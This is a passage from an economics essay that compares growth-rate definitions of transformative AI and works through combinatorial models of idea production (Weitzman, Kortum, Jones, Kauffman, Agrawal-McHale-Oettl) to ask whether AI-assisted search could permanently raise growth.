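| Half a point more (Cowen) | 2.5 | 28 | 128 |
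| Above any past frontier trend (The Gradient) | 3 | 23 | 134 |
| A doubling | 4 | 18 | 148 |
| TFP growth at three to five times its average (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal) | about 6–10 | 12–7 | 179–259 |
| Ten times the frontier rate (Erdil and Besiroglu) | 20 | 3.8 | 619 |
| 30 percent (Davidson) | 30 | 2.6 | 1,379 |

The half-point figure is the economist Tyler Cowen's forecast of what AI will do, not a definition. He argues that an extra half point would transform the world over several decades, even though nobody would notice it in any one year. The compounding figures support this, but half a point is a poor test of whether anything has changed, because American growth has varied by that much between periods without a lasting change in the trend.

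The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* sets the threshold for transformative AI at growth above 3 percent per person, which no frontier economy has ever sustained. The essay has a good reason for using growth as the measure. Researchers usually test an AI system on a list of tasks drawn up in advance, but real work may require tasks that nobody listed, and productivity growth reflects whatever work gets done. However, the essay also calls the internet "transformative", though it never came close to this threshold.

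Doubling growth sits just above that line. Rinehart (2024), in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, argues that even "a mere simple doubling of productivity" would be groundbreaking, but doesn't give a period. Productivity growing at 2 percent a year doubles every 35 years, so a doubling is only remarkable if it happens much sooner, or if it is the growth *rate* that doubles. A rate of 4 percent seems to me the most useful threshold for studying whether long-run growth can be raised, because a few decades of data could distinguish it from 2 percent, and an economy could reach it without machines taking over all the work.

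Erik Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek and Ajay Agrawal (2025) set out what economists should study if AI becomes far more powerful. They define transformative AI by a sustained rise in TFP growth to at least three to five times its historical average. The income growth this implies depends on which average you use. If TFP normally grows by 1.33 percent, enough to support income growth of 2 percent once capital has caught up, the threshold corresponds to income growth of 6 to 10 percent. If it normally grows by 1 percent, as it has over the past two decades, the range is 4.5 to 7.5 percent.

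Davidson, like Erdil and Besiroglu, asks instead whether AI could take growth completely outside modern experience. A threshold of ten times the usual rate suits that question because no boom, recovery or statistical revision could be mistaken for growth that fast. (Davidson's 30 percent is higher than ten times 2 percent because it includes population growth.) Ten years of 20 percent growth would bring about as much progress as 90 years at 2 percent. The economist Matt Clancy, whom Rinehart quotes, compares that to going from covered wagons to rocket ships, and isn't sure growth models can be trusted so far from anything they were built to explain.

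If growth must reach 30 percent a year to count as explosive, then 10 percent growth at the frontier wouldn't qualify, even though it would be extraordinary by historical standards. Showing that 30 percent growth is unlikely also gives almost no evidence about whether 4 percent growth is.

Trammell and Korinek call AI transformative if it makes capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own, with no numerical threshold. This definition is useful in theory because it identifies the cause of faster growth, which determines what happens to wages. But nobody can tell from the national accounts whether AI meets the definition, and growth could double for other reasons.

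### Is growth the right yardstick?

The industrial revolution would fail most of these tests, because British output per worker grew by an average of less than 1 percent a year. For a very long time, the growth rate showed little sign of a transformation, even as factories, cities and railways changed the country.

One reason is that GDP weights each activity by what people spend on it. Farming used to employ most people, but it became so productive that it is now a tiny part of rich economies. Harford says another doubling of farm productivity would barely raise GDP. If a sector that makes up 1 percent of the economy produces the same output with half the resources, the one-time saving is about half a percent of GDP, even though the change could end the occupation of the people who work there.

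The Gradient gives a more extreme example, an economy that produces only think-pieces and buildings. Suppose writing and construction each take half of all working time, and people want the two products in fixed proportions. If AI makes writing 100 times faster, a think-piece and a building together take 50.5 percent of the time they used to, so the economy only about doubles in size. Construction, which is no faster than before, now takes up 99 percent of working time.

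GDP also counts goods at the price buyers pay, which can be far less than they are worth. A cheap drug that saves someone's life adds only a few dollars. Free software or an online encyclopedia may add nothing directly, and may even lower GDP if it replaces something people used to buy. If a new treatment gave everyone five more healthy years of retirement, output per person would probably fall, because there would be more people but the same number of workers. Most of us would still call that treatment transformational. GDP can also miss changes in power. Nuclear weapons altered relations between states within a few years, but their effect isn't visible in a chart of American growth.

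GDP can also overstate what a change is worth. Lucas describes work by Edward Prescott on France, where output per adult and hours of work are both about 70 percent of the American level. Prescott blames French taxes for the whole difference. If he is right, adopting American taxes would raise French output by more than 40 percent, but the French would benefit only as much as they would from 20 percent more consumption, because they would lose a lot of free time. TFP growth avoids some of this problem, since it leaves out extra output that comes from working longer or saving more. That is a point in favour of Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal's definition, though TFP, like GDP, misses free goods and longer lives.

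So faster growth is good evidence of a transformation, but slow growth is weak evidence against one. Growth is the right measure of whether the economy's capacity to produce what people pay for is expanding faster than it used to. That is a narrower question, and the record on it is unusually clear.

### Why 4 percent would have no precedent

Poorer countries have grown by 4 percent or much more for decades while catching up, and the United States has grown that fast in individual booms. But trend growth in every frontier economy has so far stayed within The Gradient's ceiling of 3 percent per person. Even total US GDP, which population growth also raises, has grown by 3 percent or more in only four of the past 20 years, and never two years in a row, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget. Growth of 3 percent used to be common, which the Committee attributes largely to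 a young population and to women entering the workforce, but neither can be repeated in an ageing country where most women already work.

Almost all of a lasting increase would therefore have to come from TFP. If capital earns a third of income and hours per person stay constant, income growth of 4 percent a year requires TFP growth of about 2.7 percent. In the best ten years since the Second World War, 1959 to 1968, TFP growth averaged 1.9 percent on the Committee's figures. TFP would have to grow about 40 percent faster than that permanently.

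None of this makes a doubling impossible, and a new kind of technology might do what the old ones didn't. But people have had good reasons to expect a doubling before. Harford imagines an economist at the end of the 1960s who sees world population growing faster than ever, universities filling up, travel getting cheaper, and engineers beginning to use computers to design better computers. A forecast that growth in the leading economies was about to double would not have seemed absurd, but American growth slowed instead.

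## When does a search through combinations of ideas give steady growth, and when explosive growth?

The idea production function relates new ideas to researchers and existing ideas, but it doesn't describe how people find them. Economists have long argued that inventors mostly combine things that already exist. Gutenberg's printing press, for example, combined movable type, paper, ink and a wine press. If so, each new idea is also an ingredient for later ones, and the number of combinations left to try grows explosively. Yet growth in the richest economies has been steady. Economists have proposed two main reasons: testing combinations takes resources, and very good combinations are extremely rare.

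### More combinations than anyone can test

A recipe can either include or leave out each ingredient, so $N$ ingredients make $2^N$ possible recipes. Ten ingredients make 1,024 recipes and twenty make about a million. With 266 ingredients there are about as many recipes as atoms in the observable universe. Paul Romer helped to bring this kind of counting into growth theory in the early 1990s. In an encyclopedia entry for Econlib, an economics website, Romer works out that there are about 94 million ways to pick four elements from a periodic table of a hundred. (This counts the same four elements in a different order as a new combination. Ignoring order leaves about 3.9 million.)

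Most of these combinations will be useless. When Romer presented such numbers at a seminar, the economist George Akerlof reportedly objected that most of the combinations must be like chicken ice cream. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) argued that the need to find the good ones ultimately limits growth, because we can generate potential ideas far faster than we can turn them into something usable.

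Matt Clancy's essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* illustrates the argument with an example. In it, researchers start with 100 ideas and test every pair, and 1 percent of the pairs work. Each success joins the stock of ideas, and in the next round they test all the new pairs. Each test costs a million dollars, and the economy is the size of the United States economy in 2020 (21 trillion dollars).

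| Round | Ideas | Untested pairs | Cost of testing them all, percent of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4,950 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 149 | 6,076 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 209 | 10,710 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 316 | 28,034 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 596 | 127,540 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1,871 | 1.6 million | 7.5 |
| 6 | 17,591 | 153 million | 728 |

Through round 5, the country can afford to test every pair, and progress accelerates because the number of pairs keeps growing. In round 6, testing every pair would cost seven times the country's GDP. From then on, the research budget determines how many new ideas there are.

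Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, write Weitzman's model as

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = H\,\pi\!\left(\frac{sY}{H}\right),$$

where $A$ is the stock of useful ideas, $H$ is the number of new combinations that appear each year, and $s$ is the share of output $Y$ spent on research. The function $\pi$ gives the chance that a combination works, which rises with the amount spent on it. As $H$ becomes enormous, spending per combination shrinks towards zero. For such small amounts, the chance of success is simply proportional to spending, so $H$ cancels out:

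$$\frac{dA}{dt} \approx \pi'(0)\,sY.$$

The number of new ideas is then proportional to research spending, and extra combinations make no difference. New ideas raise output, and higher output pays for more research, so ideas, capital and output eventually all grow at the same constant rate. Weitzman assumed that society spends a fixed share of output on research. Tsur and Zemel let people choose the share and found that it still settles at a constant, as long as investment pays well enough and the economy starts with enough capital. A poorer economy may stagnate because research never becomes worthwhile.

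In Weitzman's model, unlike in semi-endogenous growth models, spending a larger share of output on research permanently raises the growth rate. If capital earns a third of income and the saving rate stays the same, doubling the research share would raise long-run growth from 2 percent to about 3.2 percent. That prediction is hard to reconcile with the American record, in which research effort has grown 23-fold without speeding up growth.

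The weakest assumption is probably that a constant fraction of combinations work. Clancy notes that growth can stop if ideas keep getting harder to combine, and can become infinite if they get easier.

### The best of many draws

Weitzman models the number of useful ideas, but some are much better than others. The light bulb was valuable because it gave better light than the candle, not because it gave people a second source of light. Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, therefore treats each research attempt as a draw from a probability distribution of techniques. Producers use only the best technique found so far.

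Progress gets harder in this model even though the distribution never changes. If researchers have made $K$ draws, the next one has about a one in $K$ chance of beating them all. For improvements to keep arriving at a constant rate, the number of draws must therefore grow exponentially, which requires ever more researchers.

Growth also depends on how large the improvements are. For productivity to grow at a steady percentage rate, the average improvement has to be the same percentage whether technology is primitive or advanced. In the working-paper version, Kortum (1994), in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, proves that only one family of distributions has this property, the Pareto distributions:

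$$\Pr(\text{draw} > x) = x^{-\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 3$, a technique twice as good is always eight times as rare, however good the current one is. This is a heavy tail, because excellent techniques are uncommon but not vanishingly rare. If the number of draws grows at rate $g_K$, productivity grows at

$$g = \frac{g_K}{\beta}.$$

If $\beta$ is 3 and the number of draws grows by 6 percent a year, productivity grows by 2 percent a year. This is the same one-third ratio that Jones reads from the American data. Kortum's model with $\beta = 3$ is equivalent to an idea production function with $\lambda = 1$ and $\phi = -2$.

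But there is no obvious reason why ideas should follow a Pareto distribution. With a thinner tail, exponentially many draws are not enough for steady growth. If the distribution is exponential, the best technique improves by constant amounts, as in Philippon's additive growth, so percentage growth falls towards zero. Kortum's model also leaves out combinations.

### Jones's theorem

Jones (2023), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, puts the two approaches together. Each recipe is a combination of ingredients, its productivity is a random draw, and the economy uses the best recipe tested so far. Let $K$ be the number of recipes tested, $Z_K$ the productivity of the best one, and $\bar F(x)$ the probability that a draw is better than $x$. The theorem is that, for any $m \ge 0$,

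$$\lim_{K\to\infty}\Pr\big[K\,\bar F(Z_K) \ge m\big] = e^{-m}.$$

$\bar F(Z_K)$ is the chance that the next recipe beats the current best. This chance shrinks as testing goes on, but the distribution of $K$ times the chance stabilizes, with an average of one. Jones compares this to temperature records. After $K$ days of measurements in an unchanging climate, the chance that today sets a record is about one in $K$.

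$K\bar F(Z_K)$ is at least $m$ exactly when all $K$ draws fall outside the top fraction $m/K$ of the distribution. Each draw does so with probability $1 - m/K$, so all of them do with probability $(1-m/K)^K$, which approaches $e^{-m}$ as $K$ grows. This holds for any continuous distribution with a strictly decreasing $\bar F$.

The shape matters for how fast productivity grows. Take an exponential tail, $\bar F(x) = e^{-\theta x}$. Since $K\bar F(Z_K)$ stays around one,

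$$K e^{-\theta Z_K} \approx 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad Z_K \approx \frac{\ln K}{\theta}.$$

If researchers have tested every recipe that $N$ ingredients can make, then $K = 2^N$ and

$$Z_K \approx \frac{\ln 2}{\theta}\,N.$$

Each new ingredient doubles the number of recipes, and each doubling adds the same amount to the productivity of the best recipe. Productivity is therefore proportional to the number of ingredients, so both grow at the same rate, $g_N$.

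For a Weibull distribution, with tail $\bar F(x) = e^{-x^\beta}$, the same steps give $Z_K \approx (\ln K)^{1/\beta}$. This is proportional to $N^{1/\beta}$, so productivity grows at rate $g_N/\beta$. A larger $\beta$ means a thinner tail and slower growth.

The normal distribution, or bell curve, behaves like a Weibull distribution with $\beta = 2$. In Clancy's example, it takes two tries on average to beat a productivity of 0, six to beat 1, and more than three million to beat 5. About 22 ingredients make that many recipes. Beating 10 requires about 77 ingredients, and beating 20 requires 294. Each doubling of productivity therefore requires almost four times as many ingredients, and the factor approaches four as productivity rises. If the number of ingredients grows by 4 percent a year, productivity eventually grows by about 2 percent a year.

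This explains steady growth without a Pareto distribution, but it still requires the number of ingredients to keep growing exponentially. Jones assumes that researchers add ingredients according to an equation like the idea production function, which makes long-run growth

$$g = \frac{1}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\lambda n}{1-\phi},$$

where $n$ is the growth rate of the number of researchers, and $\lambda$ and $\phi$ now describe how they add ingredients. Growth is still semi-endogenous. The combinatorial explosion is just enough to make up for the thin tail, so a constant number of researchers can't keep growth going any more than in the earlier models.

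Jones also assumes that the productivities of different recipes are unrelated. This is clearly false for very similar recipes, since chicken ice cream with a pinch of salt is unlikely to be much better than chicken ice cream. Jones expects the result to hold if the relationship between recipes' productivities weakens quickly as the recipes become less alike, but leaves this for future work.

### The explosive case

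Now suppose that researchers still test all $2^N$ recipes, but productivity has a Pareto tail. Since $K Z_K^{-\beta}$ stays around one,

$$Z_K \approx K^{1/\beta} = 2^{N/\beta}.$$

Each new ingredient now raises productivity by the same *percentage* instead of the same amount. The growth rate of productivity is

$$g = \frac{\ln 2}{\beta}\,\frac{dN}{dt} = \frac{\ln 2}{\beta}\,g_N\,N,$$

which is proportional to $N$. If the number of ingredients grows by 1 percent a year, growth of 2 percent becomes 4 percent after about 70 years and 8 percent after 140. By then people are about 400 times as rich as at the start, compared with 16 times if growth had stayed at 2 percent. If the number of ingredients grows by 4 percent a year, which gives steady 2 percent growth with a normal distribution, the growth rate doubles every 18 years. This is a "Type I" explosion, since growth is finite at every date.

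The next table applies the theorem to several distributions, from the heaviest tail to the thinnest. It compares the results when the number of draws grows exponentially, as in Kortum's model, with the results when it grows combinatorially.

| Distribution of productivity | Draws grow exponentially | Draws are $2^N$ and $N$ grows exponentially |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto | Steady growth | Growth rate rises in proportion to $N$ |
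| Lognormal | Growth fades to zero | Growth rate rises in proportion to $\sqrt N$ |
| Exponential | Constant amounts, so growth fades | Steady growth at $g_N$ |
| Normal | Growth fades faster | Steady growth at $g_N/2$ |
| Gompertz | Growth fades faster still | Constant amounts, so growth fades |
| Any with an upper limit | Productivity approaches a ceiling | Productivity approaches a ceiling |

The lognormal case is the most worrying for the view that steady growth is natural. Productivity is lognormal if its logarithm follows a normal distribution. Clancy defends the normal distribution because averaging many random effects tends to produce one. But if each ingredient changes a recipe's productivity by some percentage, the effects multiply, and multiplying many random effects tends to produce a lognormal distribution. So whether a full combinatorial search leads to steady or explosive growth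 could depend on whether ingredients' effects add or multiply. Both seem plausible, and the answer may differ between technologies.

The outcome also depends on whether researchers can really test $2^N$ recipes. Clancy points out that if each test takes real resources, the number of tests can grow only about as fast as the economy. That is far too slow for a thin tail, like that of the normal or exponential, so growth would fade, as in the middle column. This kind of search therefore gives steady growth if tests take real resources and the tail is Pareto, or if tests take almost no resources and the tail is thin. If tests take almost no resources and the tail is Pareto, growth explodes.

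### The adjacent possible

The biologist Stuart Kauffman and several co-authors have developed a model with no limit on testing at all. The "adjacent possible" is everything that people could make next from what already exists. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, turn it into an equation:

$$M_{t+1} - M_t = P\sum_{i=1}^{M_t}\alpha_i\binom{M_t}{i}.$$

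$M_t$ is the number of different goods in the economy, and $\binom{M_t}{i}$ is the number of ways to choose $i$ of them. Each combination of $i$ goods has a fixed probability $P\alpha_i$ of producing a valuable new good, and larger combinations are less likely to succeed. Nobody has to pay for research, because people tinker with whatever is around them.

Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, show how fast this can get out of hand. If every combination of two or more items succeeds, two items become 3, then 7, then 127, then about $10^{38}$. Much lower probabilities produce a long period of little change followed by a sudden explosion. One more item at least doubles the number of possible combinations, so it takes at most half as long to add the next item, and half as long again for the one after that. These waiting times add up to a finite total. In continuous time,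 the number of items therefore becomes infinite on a definite date, which is a "Type II" explosion. (If the equation moves in yearly steps, the numbers stay finite but soon become absurd.)

Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, prove that a random version of the process also explodes in finite time, with probability one. Combining items in pairs is enough to cause the explosion, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of items. This gives the same equation as a "Type II" explosion with $\phi = 1$.

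Old products also disappear, but this makes little difference. Steel and colleagues prove that if items can die out, the process either explodes or loses every item. In one example from Cortês and colleagues, the explosion comes after 85 steps if nothing becomes obsolete. Raising the rate of obsolescence to 99.8 percent of the level that would prevent an explosion only delays it to step 504.

Koppl and colleagues use the equation to explain the industrial revolution. They allow combinations of at most four goods, start with 50 or 88 goods in the year 1, and choose the other parameters to fit world GDP up to 2015. They argue that a takeoff was bound to happen somewhere eventually, and that England's institutions or culture were not essential. The model fits the long acceleration in Kremer's data, but a model with several adjustable parameters can match one curve without being right about the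 cause. The model also doesn't explain why world growth has slowed since the 1970s.

One variant of the model could account for a long period of steady growth. If people mostly improve single items and rarely combine them, the number of items first grows at a constant rate. In an example from Cortês and colleagues, it grows by 1 percent per step for about 200 steps, then explodes with almost no warning. So a century and a half of steady growth doesn't rule out such an explosion later. But the variant would be hard to test before the explosion began.

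Predicting the date is nearly hopeless too. In the continuous version in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024), the explosion comes at

$$t^* = t_0 + \frac{2^{-M_0}}{c\,\ln 2},$$

where $M_0$ is the number of items at time $t_0$ and $c$ is a constant that measures how easily combinations succeed. Miscounting the initial items by ten would change the waiting time by a factor of about a thousand. Koppl and colleagues themselves recall a 1960 paper that put the date of infinite world population at Friday, 13 November 2026. World population growth began to slow about a decade after that paper appeared.

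The model's most serious omission is a limit on how many combinations inventors can examine. Because it gives each combination a fixed chance of success, a thousand people could examine a trillion combinations a year as easily as a thousand combinations. Cortês and colleagues suggest that the number of inventors might limit how many inventions people can generate and test, but they leave modeling this for later work. In Weitzman's model, this kind of limit turns explosive growth into steady growth.

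### Are new ideas really combinations?

The patent record suggests that most new inventions are combinations of existing technologies. According to Jones, the best evidence comes from Ufuk Akcigit, William Kerr and Tom Nicholas, who found that the share of American patents based on a new combination of existing technologies rose from 50 percent in the 1800s to more than 75 percent in recent decades. More than 80 percent of all technologies ever developed still appear in new patents. Hyejin Youn and colleagues used the technology classes that the patent office assigns to each invention and also found that combinations are important.

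Chemistry describes what an invention contains more exactly than patent classes do. Teng (2025), in *Innovation through Recombination*, breaks drug molecules into functional groups, the standard chemical building blocks that govern how a molecule behaves. A drug counts as novel if it contains a group that no earlier drug in the data used, and as a recombination if it combines known groups in a new way.

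Of the anti-allergy drugs patented from 1990 to 2010, 79 percent were recombinations and 13 percent were novel. The share of recombinations has risen over time, while the share of novel drugs has fallen. But novel drugs were more valuable. Among drugs that reached clinical trials, those with new groups produced a larger stock-market response and more citations in later patents.

Teng then fits a growth model to these data. Without recombination, growth in the model falls by 80 percent in the short run and eventually to zero. Subsidies for novelty produce the largest short-run boost but leave long-run growth unchanged, while subsidies for recombination raise it permanently. These results depend heavily on the model's assumption that firms looking for new ingredients increasingly find ones that somebody else already has. They also come from a single group of drugs, which Teng chose partly because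 the molecules are simple.

### Which case fits the evidence?

Even if every idea is a combination, growth could be steady or explosive, depending on how many combinations researchers test and how heavy the tail is. Patents give some evidence about the number of tests. Suppose an inventor gets a patent only for beating the current best. The $K$th combination tested has a one in $K$ chance of doing so, whatever the shape of the tail, so the yearly number of patents is the number of new tests divided by $K$, the total so far. If that total grows exponentially, as in Kortum's model, the yearly number of patents stays constant. If researchers test all $2^N$ combinations of $N$ ingredients, it is proportional to the number of ingredients added each year. In the simplest version of Jones's model, the yearly number of patents then grows as fast as the number of researchers.

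Kortum built the model to explain why patenting had stayed flat. American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, and patenting by residents of France, Germany and Britain showed no trend between 1952 and 1990. But by 2019, American inventors were receiving 186,000 patents a year, and the US patent office was granting 390,000 in total. Kortum left out foreign inventors because their patents mostly come from research done abroad, while Jones includes them because American growth depends on all the ideas Americans use, including foreign ones. Jones calculates that if each patent were still worth the same percentage improvement, growth should have risen eightfold.

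Legal changes have made patents easier to get, so Jones also looks at other measures:

| Measure | Period | Growth, percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| Patents, average over 129 technology classes | 1950–1990 | 3.6 |
| "Breakthrough" patents | 1950–2002 | 3.9 |
| Breakthrough patents outside computers and electronics | 1950–2002 | 2.0 |
| Academic publications (three databases) | 1970–2020 | 3.3–4.4 |

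All of these measures rise, which favours combinatorial growth in the number of draws. The timing fits much less well. Breakthrough patents were roughly flat from 1950 to 1980, then increased about eightfold by 2002, but economic growth did not follow this pattern. Jones suggests that long and variable delays and measurement problems could explain the mismatch. Academics also have strong reasons to publish more papers whether or not they have more ideas.

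A rising number of patents is consistent with both steady and explosive growth, because a full combinatorial search produces it with either a thin tail or a Pareto tail. But with a Pareto tail, each patent is worth the same percentage improvement on average, so growth should have risen along with patents. It didn't, so if patents meant roughly the same thing in 2019 as in 1950, the typical improvement must have become smaller in percentage terms, as a thin tail predicts. This is the best evidence that combinatorial search has so far been in the steady case. If the meaning of a patent has changed, Kortum's model with a Pareto tail and exponentially growing draws could still be right.

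There is also some evidence against a thin tail. With an exponential distribution, the expected gap between the best and second-best technique stays constant in absolute terms, so it shrinks as a percentage as technology advances. If a firm's markup (how far its price exceeds its costs) depends on its lead over the next-best competitor, markups should shrink towards zero. Productivity differences between firms should also disappear, and so should much of the reward for innovation. In the data, however, markups and differences between firms persist, which a Pareto tail explains much more easily. Jones thinks these facts call for a new theory of markups. That may be right, but for now they count against the thin-tailed model.

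Testing $2^N$ recipes also seems impossible if each one needs a laboratory. Teng reports that drug companies can screen up to millions of molecules for a drug candidate. But a million tests cover every combination of only about 20 ingredients, and each additional ingredient doubles the number of tests required.

Jones replies that perhaps only good ideas take time to evaluate. People can reject chicken ice cream without making it, and chess grandmasters often find the best move without working through every line of play. The mathematician Henri Poincaré thought that useless combinations never enter an inventor's mind. In the simplest version of Jones's model, the number of record-breaking ideas per researcher is constant, so researchers could keep up with evaluating them if they could ignore all other ideas.

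This ability may have limits. In a model by Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl, researchers get worse at searching as the number of possibilities increases, which slows growth. Research teams have been getting larger, and the average patent now combines more technologies. Jones suggests that researchers may need bigger teams to evaluate more complicated recipes, in which case adding ingredients is already getting harder. Patents don't show how far researchers' judgement replaces testing, because they record the recipes that succeeded and not the ones researchers dismissed without trying.

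## Would AI that searches better raise the growth rate for good?

Researchers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations, so progress depends heavily on how well they guess which ones will work. AI already improves those guesses in some fields. A tool that improves research once and then stays the same gives a one-off gain. To raise the long-run growth rate, the guesses would have to keep getting better as the number of combinations grew.

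*Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2019) builds a growth model around this kind of help from two sorts of AI tool. One finds existing knowledge that a researcher would otherwise miss. BenchSci, for example, searches millions of papers for antibodies and other compounds that worked in earlier experiments. The other predicts which new combinations will succeed, as Atomwise does for drug molecules.

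### From ideas to discoveries

In the model, each researcher has access to $A^{\phi}$ of the world's $A$ ideas, where $\phi$ is between 0 and 1. With $\phi = 0.5$, a researcher can draw on 100 ideas out of 10,000, or 1,000 out of a million. The share falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent as the total number of ideas grows. The economist Benjamin Jones calls this problem the "burden of knowledge".

Those ideas can form $Z = 2^{A^{\phi}}$ combinations, which for 100 ideas is about $10^{30}$. Most are useless, and other people have already found many of the useful ones. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2018), who first set out the model in a working paper of the same title, assume that a researcher makes

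$$\beta\,\frac{Z^{\theta}-1}{\theta}$$

discoveries per period. The multiplier $\beta$ measures how productive research is in general. The parameter $\theta$, between 0 and 1, governs how many of the combinations turn into discoveries. If $\theta$ is 1, twice as many combinations yield about twice as many discoveries. As $\theta$ approaches zero, doubling the combinations only adds a fixed number of discoveries.

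The table shows how much this matters when the world has just 100 ideas and $\beta$ is 1.

| $\theta$ | Discoveries if $\phi=0.5$ (10 ideas within reach) | Discoveries if $\phi=0.75$ (about 32 ideas within reach) |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching 0 | 6.9 | 21.9 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 79.5 |
| 0.5 | 62 | 115,000 |
| 1 | 1,023 | 3.3 billion |

Raising $\theta$ from zero to 0.1 increases discoveries by 44 percent in the middle column and more than triples them in the last, so better prediction helps more when people know more.

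The same is true of teams. In an extended version of the model, researchers who work together pool their ideas. With $\phi = 0.5$ and $\theta = 0.1$, two researchers make 20 discoveries between them if they share nothing and 30 if they pool everything. If $\theta$ is zero, pooling adds nothing. An AI system that combined the knowledge of thousands of specialists would act like an enormous team, but it would help only if it could tell which combinations were promising.

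To get from one researcher to the whole economy, the model multiplies by $L^{\lambda}$, where $L$ is the number of researchers and $\lambda$ allows for duplicated work. When $\theta$ falls to zero, the result is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \beta \ln 2\; L^{\lambda} A^{\phi},$$

which is the standard idea production function.

To see why, suppose an inventor starts from a combination that already works and changes one idea at a time. With access to $A^{\phi}$ ideas, the inventor has about $A^{\phi}$ changes to try, far fewer than the $2^{A^{\phi}}$ possible combinations. Agrawal and colleagues interpret a $\theta$ of zero as this kind of local search, and a positive $\theta$ as the ability to search beyond nearby combinations.

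### A better multiplier

In the standard case, long-run growth is again $\lambda n/(1-\phi)$, where $n$ is the growth rate of the number of researchers. A higher $\beta$ therefore makes growth jump and then drift back to its old rate.

Growth could take a very long time to drift back down. With $\lambda = 1$, $\phi = 0.5$ and one percent more researchers each year, the economy starts out growing at 2 percent a year. Doubling $\beta$ raises that to 4 percent. Growth is still 3.7 percent after ten years, 2.9 percent after fifty and 2.5 percent after a hundred. After fifty years people are almost twice as rich as they would have been without the doubling, and eventually they are four times as rich.

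With Jones's estimate of $\phi = -2$, by contrast, income ends up only 26 percent higher. So level effects can differ greatly in size. If $\phi$ is 0.5, a level effect could look like a permanent doubling of growth for longer than anyone alive today will live.

### Better access to knowledge

A higher $\phi$ raises the long-run growth rate. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 halves $1-\phi$, which doubles growth from 2 to 4 percent. Agrawal and colleagues expect search tools to raise $\phi$ because the tools make it easier to find knowledge when someone needs it.

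But a better search tool does not necessarily raise $\phi$. With 10,000 ideas in the world, raising $\phi$ from 0.5 to 0.75 lets a researcher draw on 1,000 ideas instead of 100, ten times as many. With a million ideas, the same increase in $\phi$ lets a researcher draw on about 32 times as many. A tool that lets everyone reach ten times as many ideas, now and in the future, changes $A^{\phi}$ to $10A^{\phi}$. In the standard case, this has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by ten, which is a huge level effect but does not permanently raise growth. To keep growth at 4 percent, the number of ideas within each researcher's reach would have to grow by 3 percent a year, compared with 1 percent on the old path.

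AI could perhaps raise $\phi$. A language model trained on most of what people have published has, in a sense, access to nearly the whole stock of ideas, which would put $\phi$ close to 1, its value in fully endogenous models. But having read a paper isn't the same as being able to use it, and a lot of practical knowledge never gets written down. It is also hard to know how to measure $\phi$ for a real tool. A trial could show that researchers with the tool find more relevant papers than researchers without it, but that alone wouldn't show whether the tool had raised $\phi$ or only increased their reach once.

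The transition to 4 percent growth would also be strange. If $\phi$ rose from 0.5 to 0.75 overnight in a world of 10,000 ideas, growth would jump to 20 percent a year and still be 5.7 percent a century later. The 20 and 5.7 percent figures depend on the assumed number of ideas, which nobody knows how to count, but the eventual 4 percent does not.

### Better prediction

The most interesting parameter is $\theta$, because modern AI is best at prediction. Agrawal and colleagues assume that a new AI tool raises $\theta$, but that the growing number of combinations eventually overwhelms the tool and pushes $\theta$ back to zero. Growth speeds up for a while, then returns to its old rate. Unlike a permanent rise in $\beta$, a temporary rise in $\theta$ doesn't leave income permanently higher. The early discoveries raise income at first, but later ones become harder to find, and the gap between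 income and the path it would have followed without the tool slowly closes.

If $\theta$ instead stays fixed at any positive value, the growth rate eventually rises without bound. With $\phi = 0.5$ and a constant number of researchers, the growth rate falls until the stock of ideas reaches a turning point, then rises. The turning point is about 529 ideas for $\theta = 0.1$ and about 52,900 for $\theta = 0.01$.

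An economy on this path could look quite ordinary for a long time. Start with 10,000 ideas, a $\theta$ of 0.01 and growth of 2 percent, and keep the number of researchers constant:

| Year | Growth, percent a year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 |
| 101 | 1.5 (the lowest point) |
| 177 | 2.0 |
| 207 | 4.0 |
| 221 | Infinite |

For a century, growth slows, as it would if ideas were only getting harder to find. It later doubles from 2 to 4 percent in about thirty years and becomes infinite fourteen years after that, which makes this a "Type II" explosion. The explosion would come sooner if the number of researchers grew.

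### Does prediction have to lose?

The answer therefore depends on what happens to $\theta$ as ideas accumulate, which the model assumes rather than explains. Agrawal and colleagues justify the assumption by the power of the combinatorial explosion, but they also acknowledge that the standard case is appealing because it avoids a growth rate that rises without limit, which they argue no reasonable model or actual economy could sustain. This is a fair reason to doubt that growth would become infinite, but it gives little reason to think that AI would leave the long-run rate exactly unchanged.

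The assumption is also weaker than it needs to be. Agrawal and colleagues require only that $\theta$ approach zero as $A$ grows. But discoveries depend on $Z^{\theta}$, which equals $2^{\theta A^{\phi}}$, so what matters is whether $\theta$ falls fast enough to offset the growth of $A^{\phi}$. Working through the equation gives four cases:

| As the stock of ideas grows, $\theta$ … | Long-run result |
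|---|---|
| falls faster than $A^{-\phi}$ | Growth and income return to the old path |
| falls in proportion to $A^{-\phi}$ | Level effect |
| falls slightly more slowly, so that $2^{\theta A^{\phi}}$ grows like $A^{\kappa}$ | Growth rate rises to $\lambda n/(1-\phi-\kappa)$, if $\phi+\kappa$ is below 1 |
| falls much more slowly, or stops above zero | Explosive growth |

The following two cases are too similar to distinguish with any available data. Suppose $\phi = 0.5$ and the stock of ideas grows from 10,000 to a million. If $\theta$ falls by a factor of 10, AI has a level effect. If $\theta$ falls by a factor of about 6.7 and continues on the same path, with $\kappa = 0.25$, long-run growth eventually doubles from 2 to 4 percent.

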